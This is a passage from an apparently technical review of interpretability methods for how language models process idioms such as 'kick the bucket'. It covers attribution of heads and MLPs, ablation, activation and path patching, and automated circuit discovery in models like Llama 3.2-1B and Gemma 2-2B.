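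A head that attends equally to all tokens leaves a residue even if it only writes a fixed vector $v_i$ for each word, multiplied by the attention weight. At the last token of a bare three-word phrase, it writes the average of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. Its piece is therefore the same residue that an average readout leaves, with coefficients −1/6, 1/3 and −1/6, even though we now read only the last token. Lead-in tokens shrink this residue. If $k$ tokens come before the phrase in every run, the coefficient of each outer word is $-1/((k+2)(k+3))$, which is −1/12 with only a start marker and −1/110 with eight tokens. The middle word's coefficient shrinks even faster. Real heads attend unequally, so some residue will remain, but most of it should be common to the idiom and a well-matched literal phrase.

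Dropping "kick" also moves "the bucket" one position earlier, which matters most if "the" becomes the first token. Baroni and colleagues found that the first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium is typically almost ten times as long as the others. In over half of the original model's heads, the first token received at least 30% of the attention. A head could therefore have a large piece because it attends to "the" as the first token in one run and to the start of a longer text in another. Using the same lead-in for all spans solves most of this. We can check for effects of position by repeating the calculation with lead-ins of different lengths and keeping only the components whose shares are stable.

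Shares can also be large and cancel each other. For example, shares of 6, −4 and 1.5 add up to 3.5, so the largest is 171% of the synergy vector and the negative one is −114%. Reporting only the 171% would be misleading. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports a case of cancellation in a very small model with two heads, which is given two names and has to output the right one. One head adds to the scores of both names, while the other head's output points roughly from the wrong name to the right one. When the two outputs are added, the wrong name's score largely cancels. For idioms, one head might similarly add both readings while another suppresses the literal one. Their separate shares would be hard to interpret without looking at what each head writes for each reading.

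The opposite problem arises when a meaning is spread across many heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) studies three attention behaviours, including attention to the previous token, and finds that the parts of the model's weights responsible for them usually span several heads. Forty heads with a direct share of 1% each could together matter more than one head with 10%, even though none of them would stand out in a ranking. We can therefore sum the direct shares of all the heads in a layer before we compare individual heads.

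A late component may only amplify what earlier components wrote. If an early MLP writes 0.5 in the death direction and a late MLP responds to that direction by writing another 2.5, the late MLP gets a much larger share but adds nothing new about the idiom. It's therefore useful to calculate the synergy vector after every layer and see where it first separates from the controls. The model may also represent a meaning in one direction first and convert it to another later. The component that wrote the early version then gets a share close to zero when its output is projected on a late synergy vector. The early heads that Gomes and Oh and colleagues found could therefore matter for an idiom even if their direct shares are small at the depth where Jansma found the surplus.

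The direction itself may also contain more than meaning. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), Feucht, Wallace and Bau tested analogies such as "Athens − Greece" on the internal vectors of Llama-2-7b. With the raw vectors, the nearest word was the right capital at best about half the time. When they first transformed the vectors with the weights of heads that copy word meanings, accuracy rose to about the level the model reaches when prompted with the task. For analogies about word forms, such as "code" and "coding", using the weights of heads that copy the literal word raised accuracy from about 30% to 80%.

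The synergy vector is also a difference between internal vectors, so applying the same transformation might separate figurative meaning from information about spelling or word form. But the result would not identify which components wrote the vector. Feucht and colleagues speculate that later MLPs have learned to work within the space that the concept-copying heads write to, so a synergy vector in that space could come from either the heads or the MLPs.

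### Scoring heads by what they write

Attention weights show where a head gets its information but not what it writes. Researchers often use them to look for important heads. For "kick the bucket", they might pick the heads with a high attention weight from "bucket" to "kick". Such a head might write something about dying, something about feet, or almost nothing in the directions that matter.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) tested this distinction on a different task in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. They hid a sentence in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and asked a question that the model could answer only by understanding the sentence, not by copying a matching word. In their illustration, a head has to attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write the name "Yuki". Head A gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but adds nothing to the score of "Yuki".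 Head B gives it a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to that score. Ranking the heads by attention puts head A first, although head B supplies the answer.

Their score multiplies the attention weight by what the head writes in the direction of the answer. For a head at output step $t$ and a source token $j$,

$$\phi_{t,j} = \alpha_{t,j}\; u_y^{\top} W_O v_j$$

where $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ the information the head reads from the token, $W_O$ the matrix that maps it back to the residual stream, and $u_y$ the direction that raises the score of answer $y$. They add up $\phi$ over the hidden sentence and subtract the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the remaining text. In a worked example with invented numbers, a 12-token sentence contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. An average 12-token stretch of the rest therefore contributes 0.23,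 which leaves a score of about 4.5. If a head writes equally strongly towards the answer from every token, the score depends only on where the head attends, and the two approaches agree.

The same formula works for idioms if we replace $u_y$ with $\hat{g}$. It splits each head's contribution at "bucket" into parts from "kick", "the", "bucket" and the lead-in. If we compute these parts for all four runs and combine them with the usual signs, they add up to the head's direct share. We could use them to check whether a head with a large share gets it from "kick".

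To test whether the high-scoring heads mattered, Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query, the vector that determines where it attends, with a fixed average. They did this in six models and scored how closely the generated answers matched the correct ones, from 0 to 1. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads reduced the score from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the best earlier attention-based method reduced it to 0.292, and disabling random heads made little difference. The model still recalled stored facts and did simple arithmetic nearly as well as before, so it still worked as a whole.

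The earlier method differed from the new score in more than one way, so a second comparison used a version of the new score based only on attention weights. With 50 heads disabled, Qwen3-8B kept 0.148 when the heads were chosen by this version and 0.000 when they were chosen by the full score. Qwen3-32B kept 0.346 and 0.077. Two models showed little difference, and in Gemma-3-27B the attention-only score did better, leaving 0.118 with 20 heads disabled, compared with 0.369 for the full score. Including what heads write therefore finds important heads more reliably in these models, though it is not always best.

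One objection is that this test is circular, because if we choose heads that write towards the answer, disabling them must reduce the answer's score. Gema and colleagues respond by disabling the heads with the most negative scores, which they interpret as heads that support the answer from elsewhere in the text, and find that this does no damage. This control is weaker than it seems, because a head that reads the hidden sentence and pushes the answer down also gets a negative score, and we wouldn't expect removing it to do damage. Direct shares face the same objection, since removing a component that writes much of the synergy vector will usually shorten that vector. A fairer test would measure something that wasn't used to choose the component, such as whether the model still continues the sentence as if someone had died.

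The experiment is better evidence for the scoring method than for which heads to look for in idioms. The heads it found retrieve information from earlier in the text. But nothing in "he kicked the bucket" states that the phrase means dying, so the model has to get that meaning from its weights. When Gema and colleagues disabled these heads, the model could still recall the stored facts they tested. Their score also covers only heads, while a large part of an idiom's synergy vector may come from MLPs.

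Gema and colleagues also compared their ranking with activation patching, which copies one head's output from a run with the hidden sentence into a run without it. Both methods ranked mostly late-layer heads highest, but their top tens shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Some of the heads that only their score identified may write something that later layers cancel. Others may contribute alongside parallel heads, so that changing one alone has little effect. Gema and colleagues therefore treat their top heads as important collectively and don't claim that each is necessary.

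## Ablating and patching components at the idiom

A direct share shows what a component wrote at "bucket", but the figurative reading may not depend on that output. Researchers test this by ablating the component or by using activation patching to replace its output with one from another text. Oh and colleagues did both with far more idioms than Gomes, so most of the causal evidence about idioms comes from their experiments.

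### Removing a component's output

Take the sentence "he would kick the bucket because he was so". A likely next word is "old" if the idiom means dying, and "angry" if he kicks a real bucket. An ablation has four steps:

1. Run the model normally and record a score, such as the probability of "old".
2. Choose a component and the token positions at which to remove its output.
3. Run the model again, overwrite the output at those positions with zeros or with an average, and let the later layers compute from the altered vector.
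4. Compare the two scores.

If "old" becomes much less likely, the component was necessary for the figurative reading of this sentence. But a head can do different things at different tokens. Removing its output everywhere also removes what it does at "because" or "so", where it may only carry a meaning that has already been built. To test whether it helps build the meaning, we should remove its output only at "kick", "the" and "bucket".

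Researchers don't agree on what should replace an ablated component's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that some use zeros while others add random noise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider an average slightly more principled than zero, which has no special meaning for a component's output. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector in every text, and only a small part of it varies with the phrase. Replacing the output with zeros also removes the constant part, and that alone may cause later layers to fail. An average keeps the constant part, but it also keeps anything else the averaged texts have in common. If we average over idiom sentences, we keep any signal that marks a phrase as an idiom and remove only what is specific to each one.

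A component may have contributed even if ablating it doesn't change the score. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until another head is ablated, then replace part of its effect. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so only about 30% of the first head's effect was visible.

### Copying an output from another phrase

Patching requires two texts. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method to non-experts using "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". We run the model on the first and save one component's output. We then run it on the second twice, once normally and once with the saved output replacing that component's own, and see whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

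We can copy a component's output between an idiom and a literal phrase in either direction. Copying it from "kick the bucket" into the literal phrase tests whether that output is sufficient to produce the figurative reading. Copying from the literal phrase into the idiom tests whether the idiom's original output was necessary for that reading. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results, and that both depend on the text chosen for comparison.

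A small invented model shows why. It is adapted from their example in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron then produces "Prize". Suppose one head only copies the verb to the position of the last word. An MLP there writes the meaning of dying only if its input contains both "kick" and "bucket". The table shows what we would conclude from patching each component at the last word.

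| Second phrase | Head necessary? | Head sufficient? | MLP necessary? | MLP sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lift the bucket" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "kick the basket" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "read the letter" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

With "kick the basket", the head's output is the same in both runs, so copying it changes nothing and we miss the head. With "read the letter", copying it brings "kick" to the position of "letter", which is not enough for the MLP. The head carries half of what the MLP needs, so it would be wrong here to conclude, following *PatchLens*, that an unchanged answer means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

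The MLP passes every test, but it depends on the attention head. The MLP output copied during patching comes from a run in which the head had already supplied the verb. Path patching can reveal this dependence.

### Side effects and scores

Both interventions give later layers a vector that no text would have produced, which may make the model behave erratically. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show how much this can affect results. They looked for the MLPs that GPT-2 XL uses to recall facts, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower. They disrupted the landmark's name by adding random noise to its embeddings or substituting another landmark, then restored the original MLP outputs a few layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak was barely visible when they substituted another landmark.

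In GPT-2 Small, noise even made a layer 0 head that helps the model detect a repeated name appear to hurt the model's performance, probably because the noise disrupted the head's attention. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend substituting real words. An average over many texts has a milder form of the same problem, because it is also a vector that no single text produces.

The choice of score also affects the result. A model computes a number for every word, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If an intervention raises one word's logit by 2 and leaves the others alone, a probability of 0.30 becomes 0.76, but a probability of 0.001 becomes only 0.007. The same change in logit can therefore look large in one sentence and negligible in another when measured by probability. Zhang and Nanda prefer the difference between two logits, which for our sentence could be the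 logit of "old" minus that of "angry".

### Ablating layers in Llama 3.2-1B

Oh and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.2-1B, which has 16 layers of 32 heads. They also tested Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and report that early layers were crucial in all of them. They put each idiom into a sentence that breaks off after "because he was so", "because it was a" or a similar phrase. This leaves both readings open, and the next word shows which one the model favours.

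To find suitable next words, they had a larger model, Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct, write two paraphrases of each idiom sentence. For "kick the bucket" these were "he would die because he was so" and "he would kick the container because he was so". They then compared the larger model's logits after the two paraphrases. The 20 words that gained most from the figurative paraphrase form the list $C_f$, and the 20 that gained most from the literal one form $C_l$. The scores for a sentence $s$ are the total probabilities of the two lists:

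$$F(s) = \sum_{c \in C_f} p(c \mid s), \qquad L(s) = \sum_{c \in C_l} p(c \mid s)$$

Some of the lists are sensible. For "he would blow his own horn because he was a", the figurative words include "genius" and "winner", and the literal ones include "musician" and "trumpet". Others are poor. The figurative list for "they were up the creek because they were a" contains "new", "long" and "day", which have little to do with being in trouble. The one for "they left him out in the cold" contains "black" and "disabled", which Oh and colleagues flag as stereotypes from the larger model. Such words make $F$ and $L$ less precise, but they are unlikely to explain why only some layers matter.

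For each layer, Oh and colleagues replaced the output of either the attention heads or the MLP at the idiom's tokens with its average over all idiom sentences. Replacing the attention output in layer 1 had the clearest effect, lowering $F$ by 0.30 and raising $L$ by 0.16. Replacing an early MLP's output had a similar effect, and the difference between the changes in $F$ and $L$ was significant in layers 0 to 3. After layer 4, replacing either kind of output made almost no difference.

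Oh and colleagues conclude that early layers retrieve the figurative reading and suppress the literal one. The evidence for retrieval is stronger. Since all probabilities add up to 1, the 0.30 that the figurative words lost had to go to other words, and 0.16 went to the literal words. Perhaps the early layers had been suppressing the literal words, or perhaps those words were the next most likely candidates. To tell these apart, we could check whether the literal words' logits also rise relative to those of unrelated words.

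As a control, Oh and colleagues removed the same outputs from the paraphrases. The MLP in layer 0 mattered for every kind of sentence, so its effect on idioms is weak evidence that it has a specific role in processing them. Zhang and Nanda likewise note that the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task. In Oh and colleagues' tests, however, removing the layer 1 MLP hurt the idiom's reading significantly more than either paraphrase's. Their early attention results show a similar contrast.

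This is good evidence that idioms depend more on early processing, but it doesn't show that the layers contain a mechanism used only for idioms. "Die" is a single word, so the model doesn't have to gather its meaning from several tokens. In "kick the container", later tokens can attend to "kick" and "container" separately and may not need a combined meaning at "container". A familiar name such as "Red Cross" would be a harder test, because the model has to combine its words too.

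The flat results after layer 4 don't show that later tokens have stopped using the vectors at the idiom, although Oh and colleagues also draw that conclusion. Ablating layer 10's output removes only what that layer adds, so later tokens can still use everything that earlier layers wrote. In an earlier version of the paper, blocking the last token's attention to the idiom lowered $L$ at layers 11 and 13, so at least some information was still moving from the idiom to the last token at those layers.

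### Twenty idiom heads

Oh and colleagues next removed the heads one at a time at the idiom's tokens. They ranked the heads by how much $F$ fell and, separately, by how much $L$ rose, then kept 20 that ranked high on both. To check that the effects didn't depend on a few idioms, they redrew the set of sentences 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated each head's average effect. Because they tested heads individually, they could have missed a pair that does the same job, since one head could still do it when the other was removed.

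They then tested whether the components they had found were sufficient. They copied the outputs of the 20 idiom heads and the early MLPs at the idiom's tokens into the model's run on the literal paraphrase, so the model processed "kick the container" with some early outputs from "kick the bucket".

| Copied components | Change in $F$ (SD) | Change in $L$ (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Idiom heads and early MLPs | +0.17 (0.49) | −0.29 (0.58) |
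| Random components | −0.008 (0.09) | −0.005 (0.11) |

If the average covers all 245 idioms, the standard error of the +0.17 is $0.49/\sqrt{245}$, or about 0.03, so the average effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the standard deviation is almost three times the mean. If the changes follow a bell curve, $F$ fell for a little over a third of the idioms. The average is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with any one idiom, such as "kick the bucket".

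The spread is also surprisingly large for a total probability, which can only range from 0 to 1. A mean change of −0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.58 implies a root-mean-square change of 0.65. An earlier version of the paper reported changes of +0.51 and −0.92 for the chosen components, and −1.83 in $L$ for the random ones. A sum of probabilities can't fall by 1.83, so those values were either wrong or on another scale. The final values are possible, but we should trust their direction more than their size.

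A bigger problem is that most of the random control heads are in later layers than the idiom heads. The paper lists 18 of the 20 idiom heads in layers 0 to 3, but only 4 of the 20 random ones. The layer experiment had already shown that changes at the idiom's tokens do almost nothing after layer 4, so most of the random heads were in places where even an important head might have had no effect. The comparison shows that early components matter more than late ones, which we already knew, but not that these 20 heads matter more than other early heads.

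Oh and colleagues also compared each head's output for the idiom with its output for the literal paraphrase. The average cosine similarity was 0.76 for idiom heads and 0.87 for random heads, which they take as a sign of specialisation. But they also tested 20 "semantic" heads, chosen because removing them favours the figurative reading. These averaged 0.80, much closer to the idiom heads, and 14 of them are also in layers 0 to 3. Early heads work with vectors that are still close to the individual words, which differ between the two sentences. Much of the gap between idiom heads and random heads may therefore come from depth.

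Oh and colleagues copied heads and MLPs together, so we also can't tell how much the heads contributed. The heads may have contributed little for "kick the container", because its verb is the same as the idiom's. A head that only moves "kick" to the last word would write much the same thing in both runs, as in the "kick the basket" row of the invented model.

The MLP in layer 0 mostly processes individual words, so copying its output may only restore the information that the word is "bucket". Unpatched components could then assemble the idiom as usual. Copying the heads alone, the layer 0 MLP alone and the MLPs of layers 1 to 3 alone would show whether the patched components assemble the idiom themselves or only restore the word.

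The paraphrases add some noise. Each had to have the same number of tokens as its idiom, which seems to have produced odd phrases such as "arch spine backwards" for "bend over backwards" and "removed him from fishing tackle" for "let him off the hook". The model's interpretation of such phrases may be unstable even before any intervention, which could explain part of the large spread.

### From the idiom to the next word

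The figurative meaning still has to get from "bucket" to "so", where the model predicts the next word. Oh and colleagues first looked for it at the tokens in between. They listed each idiom sentence's nearest neighbours using the model's vectors at one token, did the same for the paraphrases using a separate embedding model's vectors, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. After layer 4, the neighbour lists at "because" overlapped more with those of the figurative paraphrases than with those of the literal ones.

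They then patched the whole residual-stream vector at "because", one layer at a time. The earlier version of the paper reports these changes for Llama 3.2-1B, mostly at their largest in the middle layers:

| Copied from | Copied into | Change in $F$ | Change in $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative paraphrase | Idiom | up to +0.01 | about 0 |
| Literal paraphrase | Idiom | about −0.09 | +0.22 |
| Another idiom | Idiom | −0.09 | not significant |
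| Idiom | Literal paraphrase | +0.26 | −0.17 |
| Idiom | Figurative paraphrase | −0.07 | +0.10 |

Patching from another idiom gives the most useful result, since it removes everything at "because" that is specific to the original. It made figurative words less likely but hardly affected literal words. The figurative reading therefore depends on the vector at "because", while the literal reading can reach the last token without it. The first row also fits this account. If "because" already carries mainly the figurative reading, replacing its vector with that of "he would die because" should change little.

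The separation isn't complete, since the route through "because" also carries some literal information. When Oh and colleagues copied the vector from another idiom, words that fit that other idiom became more likely in both readings, though the figurative words gained more.

Blocking attention between particular tokens provides evidence for the direct route. When the last token could not attend to the idiom, $L$ fell at layers 11 and 13. When "because" could not attend to the idiom at layer 5, $F$ fell by 0.02 and $L$ rose by 0.02. These changes go in the expected directions, but at least those at layer 5 are small, perhaps because each test blocked only one layer. Blocking several neighbouring layers at once would be a stronger test.

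All of these results concern the token after the idiom, so the components that act there may differ from those that build the meaning. That token, "because", also starts a new clause. The swaps by Li, Andersen and Lewis had strong effects at the end of a sentence too, so models may often gather the meaning of a clause where it ends.

### Adding context before the idiom

In other experiments, Oh and colleagues placed a sentence before the idiom to favour one reading. For "kick the bucket", the figurative context was "his breath rattled after every step" and the literal one was "the vending machine ate his coins". They report that this context had an effect from the earliest layer. With a literal context, early attention and MLP layers suppressed the figurative reading, and later attention layers adjusted the reading further where it conflicted with the context.

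Psycholinguists have long debated whether people grasp an idiom's figurative meaning directly or reject the literal one first. If context already affects the first layer, the model doesn't follow a fixed order of retrieving one reading and then checking it against the context. A component that looks necessary in a sentence without context may then matter much less when the context favours the literal reading. Researchers who claim to have found an "idiom head" should therefore report the contexts in which they tested it.

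The context can also change the model's next-word prediction without affecting how it processes the idiom. After "the vending machine ate his coins", "he was so" makes "angry" likely whatever he did in between. Putting the same context before "he would leave because he was so", which contains no idiom, would measure this direct effect. Only the part of the shift beyond this effect would be evidence about how the model processes the idiom.

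### Using the synergy vector as the score

With a few changes, the experiment by Oh and colleagues could show whether the early heads and MLPs contribute to the synergy vector. The most convenient control replaces the verb, as in "he would lift the bucket because he was so". The spans "the bucket" and "the" then drop out of the difference between the two synergy vectors:

$$D = \big[f(\text{kick the bucket}) - f(\text{kick the})\big] - \big[f(\text{lift the bucket}) - f(\text{lift the})\big]$$

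A single run on each sentence is enough, because the vectors at "the" and "bucket" give $D$ and the end of the same run gives $F$ and $L$. We also avoid feeding the model an ungrammatical start such as "he would the bucket".

The experiment would then go as follows:

1. Choose idioms for which $D$ is clearly longer than the same difference between two literal verbs, such as "lift" and "move".
2. Replace a component's output at "the" and "bucket" with the same average in both runs, and calculate the new difference $D_{\text{abl}}$.
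3. In a separate test, copy the component's outputs at "the" and "bucket" from the "kick" run into the "lift" run, and calculate $D_{\text{patch}}$.
4. Record $F$ and $L$ in every run.

Two scores summarise the result for each component:

$$N = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{abl}} \cdot D}{\lVert D \rVert^2}, \qquad S = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{patch}} \cdot D}{\lVert D \rVert^2}$$

$N$ measures necessity. If $D$ has length 3.3 and 0.6 of it remains in the original direction after the ablation, $N$ is 1 − 0.6/3.3, or 0.82. $S$ measures sufficiency. It is 1 if the copied output makes "lift the bucket" match "kick the bucket" along $D$, and 0 if it changes nothing along $D$.

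The choice between zeros and an average matters less here than in the original experiment, because the direct contribution of any constant we insert cancels in $D$. The constant can still affect $D$ through later layers, so both are worth trying.

We should first test the 20 idiom heads, the layer 0 MLP and the MLPs of layers 1 to 3 separately, and compare each with other components from the same layers. We should also calculate $D$ layer by layer. If removing the early heads makes $D$ shrink only in the later layers, those heads probably supply information that later components use to write the surplus. It would also be better to report $N$ and $S$ for each idiom, because the effects varied widely in the original experiment.

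Comparing $N$ with the change in $F$ would show whether the model uses the surplus. If removing a component shrinks $D$ and makes "old" less likely, the component probably helps build a meaning that the prediction depends on. If $D$ shrinks but "old" remains as likely, the prediction may rely on another part of the vector, or a later component may have compensated. If "old" becomes less likely but $D$ stays the same, the component matters for the prediction but is not a source of the synergy vector at that layer.

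## Tracing how attention joins the words of an idiom

Ablating a head at "bucket" can show that the figurative reading depends on that head, but not where that head's information came from or which later component used it. To find out, researchers patch single connections between components and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Gomes used this approach to map how attention heads in Gemma 2-2B combine the words of an idiom.

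### Patching one connection

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found heads that, at the last word, copy a name from earlier in the sentence, and other heads that keep them from copying "John". Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for all later components at once, so it can't show which of them the head affects directly. Path patching replaces the output only for a chosen component.

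The receiver can be a single input of another head. From the vector at each position, a head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Its output at position $i$ is

$$\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}$$

The query at "bucket" determines which earlier tokens match. The key at "kicked" determines how well that token matches, and the value at "kicked" is the information that moves to "bucket" if it does. In the example with Mary and John, the heads that block "John" act on the queries of the copying heads. This changes where the copying heads attend but not how they copy.

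*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of paths and used it to test a well-known account of how models repeat text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model predicts "athan". According to the account, an early head marks the first "athan" as preceded by "N". A later head at the final "N" then has a query that matches this mark, and it copies "athan". In a two-layer model without MLPs, these routes explained only 28% of what the copying heads contributed to the model's predictions. Adding routes through other first-layer heads raised this to 49%, which still left about half of the contribution unexplained.

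### Pruning the connections automatically

Gemma 2-2B has 208 attention heads, each with three inputs at every token, so testing connections by hand is slow. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the work with an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Choose a text that shows the behaviour, a corrupted version that doesn't, and a score.
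2. Start with the graph of all connections between components.
3. Work backwards from the output, replacing one connection at a time with its value from the corrupted text.
4. If the score gets worse by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the connection replaced for good. Otherwise restore it.

The connections that remain form the circuit. On the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier manual work had found. But Conmy and colleagues report that the result depends heavily on the choice of score and corrupted text. ACDC also tends to miss components that make the right answer less likely.

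When heads are redundant, ACDC's result depends on the order in which it tests them. If either of two heads can move information about "kick" to the position of "bucket", ACDC discards the one it tests first, and the other then looks essential.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that this kind of arbitrariness is common. They ran ACDC 75 times on a copying task in five Pythia models, varying only the words in the prompts and how common they were. The circuits had different connections, but connections that seemed specific to rare or common words also helped with words of other frequencies. In the four larger models, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They advise testing each circuit on the other inputs before concluding that different circuits reflect different mechanisms.

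### The search in Gemma 2-2B

For each idiom, Gomes wrote an idiom sentence ("That was a piece of cake"), corrupted versions ("That was a slice of cake") and a plain paraphrase ("That was easy"). Each replacement word in the corrupted versions had to keep the grammar and nearly the same literal meaning but lose the figurative one. For example, "booted" can replace "kicked", but "kicks" can't, because "kicks the bucket" still means dying. The replacement's embedding also had to be close to the original's.

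ACDC normally scores the model's final predictions. Gomes instead used the cosine similarity between the last-token vectors of the idiom sentence and the paraphrase at an early layer $L$:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{x}_M^L \cdot \mathbf{x}_H^L}{\lVert \mathbf{x}_M^L \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{x}_H^L \rVert}$$

Here $M$ is the paraphrase and $H$ is the idiom sentence with some connections patched. $L$ is the layer after which the idiom's similarity to the paraphrase stops increasing relative to that of its corrupted versions, which was layer 4 or 5 for all eight idioms. For "a piece of cake", the cosine similarity with "That was easy" reached about 0.6 by layer 4, while the corrupted versions stayed at or below about 0.45. The difference between these values is more informative than the 0.6 alone, because a language model's vectors tend to point in similar directions whatever the text.

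The search kept every connection that changed the cosine by more than a threshold $\tau$ in either direction, so it could also find heads that suppress the figurative reading. Gomes chose $\tau$ separately for each corruption, between 0.003 and 0.010, based on how the circuit's size changed with it. He acknowledges that this choice is partly subjective. He used four corruptions per idiom, two for each of its key words, and merged the four resulting circuits by keeping every connection that appeared in any of them and assigning it the largest effect it had.

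Gomes suggests that the information the heads exchange in layers 0 to 2 stays in the residual stream until later layers process it. For "a piece of cake", the cosine diverges from that of the corrupted versions only in layers 3 and 4. Across the eight idioms, the exchange happens at the last word except for one head, which acts at "of".

Some of this pattern follows from how Gomes set up the search. He never patched the connection that carries a token's own vector from one layer to the next, including what the MLPs add to it. He also left out attention from a token to itself and removed heads that attend only to words before the idiom. The search doesn't cover layers after $L$. The circuits therefore trace how attention brings the idiom's words together. Gomes notes that the final, simplified circuits generally don't reproduce the full model's behaviour.

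The MLPs still affect the score because they process the heads' output. A fall in the cosine therefore measures a head's total effect, not just its direct effect.

### Heads that recur across idioms

Four heads stand out in Gomes's results. Each is written as (layer, head), with both numbers counted from zero. The table shows how much the cosine fell when each head was patched in the search, and a dash means an effect of 0.01 or less.

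| Idiom | (1,2) | (1,3) | (1,5) | (2,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kicked the bucket | – | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| hit the sack | – | 0.02 | – | 0.15 |
| under the weather | 0.16 | – | – | 0.14 |
| pulling your leg | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.11 |
| missed the boat | 0.03 | – | – | 0.09 |
| faced the music | – | 0.09 | – | 0.09 |
| a piece of cake | – | – | 0.15 | – |
| rocket science | 0.03 | – | 0.02 | – |

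Head (2,0) matters for six of the eight idioms, and Gomes calls it the clearest example of an idiom head. The other three heads each matter for three or four. For "a piece of cake", the effect of (1,5) is about as large as the idiom's lead over its closest corrupted version. For "rocket science", no head had an effect above 0.03. Either attention between the two words contributes little there, or several heads contribute and compensate for each other.

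Two of the paraphrases cast doubt on part of the result for (2,0). Gomes compared "You missed the boat" with "You missed the opportunity", and "He faced the music" with "He faced the consequences". Both paraphrases repeat the idiom's verb. A head that only moves "missed" to the last word would make "boat" and "opportunity" more alike, even without a figurative meaning. Replacing "missed" with "skipped" would then lower the cosine for a literal reason. These idioms also have the two smallest effects for (2,0). A paraphrase such as "You were too late" would avoid the problem.

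### Queries and keys in head (2,0)

Gomes next tested whether (2,0) recognises idioms by a shared property. If it did, the queries and keys of all idiom words would have a large component along the same direction, and "bucket" would match both "kicked" and "missed". For four idioms, he took the head's query at the last word and its key at the verb, then multiplied every query by every key. The last row gives the average product when he replaced the idiom's noun with a similar one, such as "pail" for "bucket".

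| Query from | Key: kicked | Key: hit | Key: missed | Key: faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bucket | 72 | 50 | 10 | 22 |
| sack | 14 | 81 | 25 | 44 |
| boat | 18 | 6 | 70 | 8 |
| music | 8 | 40 | 0 | 81 |
| Replacement noun | 66 | 50 | 30 | −3 |

The products for words from the same idiom range from 70 to 81, while products for words from different idioms are at most 50 and average about 20. This is good evidence against a single "idiom direction" in this head, though it comes from only four idioms. Gomes concludes that each idiom has its own direction, which its two key words share.

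How much these gaps affect attention depends on whether the products in the table have already been scaled. Attention weights grow exponentially with the product, but models usually divide it first by the square root of the head's dimension, which is 16 here. If the table gives the products before this division, "hit" would get about a quarter of the weight that "kicked" gets from the query at "bucket". If it gives them after the division, the weight on "hit" would be practically zero.

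The replacement nouns are more informative about individual idioms because they form phrases that the model could encounter. "Kicked the pail" is literal, yet the average product for "kicked" falls only from 72 to 66. So (2,0) seems to attend to "kicked" almost as strongly from "pail" as from "bucket". Gomes accepts this and suggests that a general "bucket-ness" is enough to trigger the head. But (2,0) also has its largest effect on the idiom "kicked the bucket". The head moves information about the verb to the last word, and something else must distinguish the idiom from the literal phrase. The head is much more selective for "faced the music", where the product falls from 81 to −3 when "musical" or "songs" replaces "music".

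The products for mixed pairs combine queries and keys from different sentences. The 50 for "bucket" and "hit", for example, uses the query from "He kicked the bucket" and the key from "He hit the sack". By layer 2, the vector at "bucket" may already contain information about "kicked", so its query may match that verb's key more strongly. Running the model on "He hit the bucket" could give a different product.

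Gomes found evidence that earlier attention changes later queries, an effect he calls "augmented reception". When he replaced only "piece" with "chunk", the token "cake" stayed the same, so its query in layer 2 could change only if an earlier head had moved information from the replaced word. The search kept the query connection into head (2,1), so this change mattered for the score. Similarly, when he replaced "the" in "kicked the bucket" with "a" or "this", changes in the queries at "bucket" affected heads (2,0) and (1,5).

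Gomes interprets this as a way to use attention efficiently. If early layers detect a possible idiom, later heads can attend more to its words and less to words in literal phrases, such as "slice" in "a slice of cake". The experiments show that queries depend on earlier words of the idiom. But stacked attention layers make that possible in any phrase, and he didn't test whether the effect is stronger in idioms than in familiar literal phrases.

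### Idioms or grammar?

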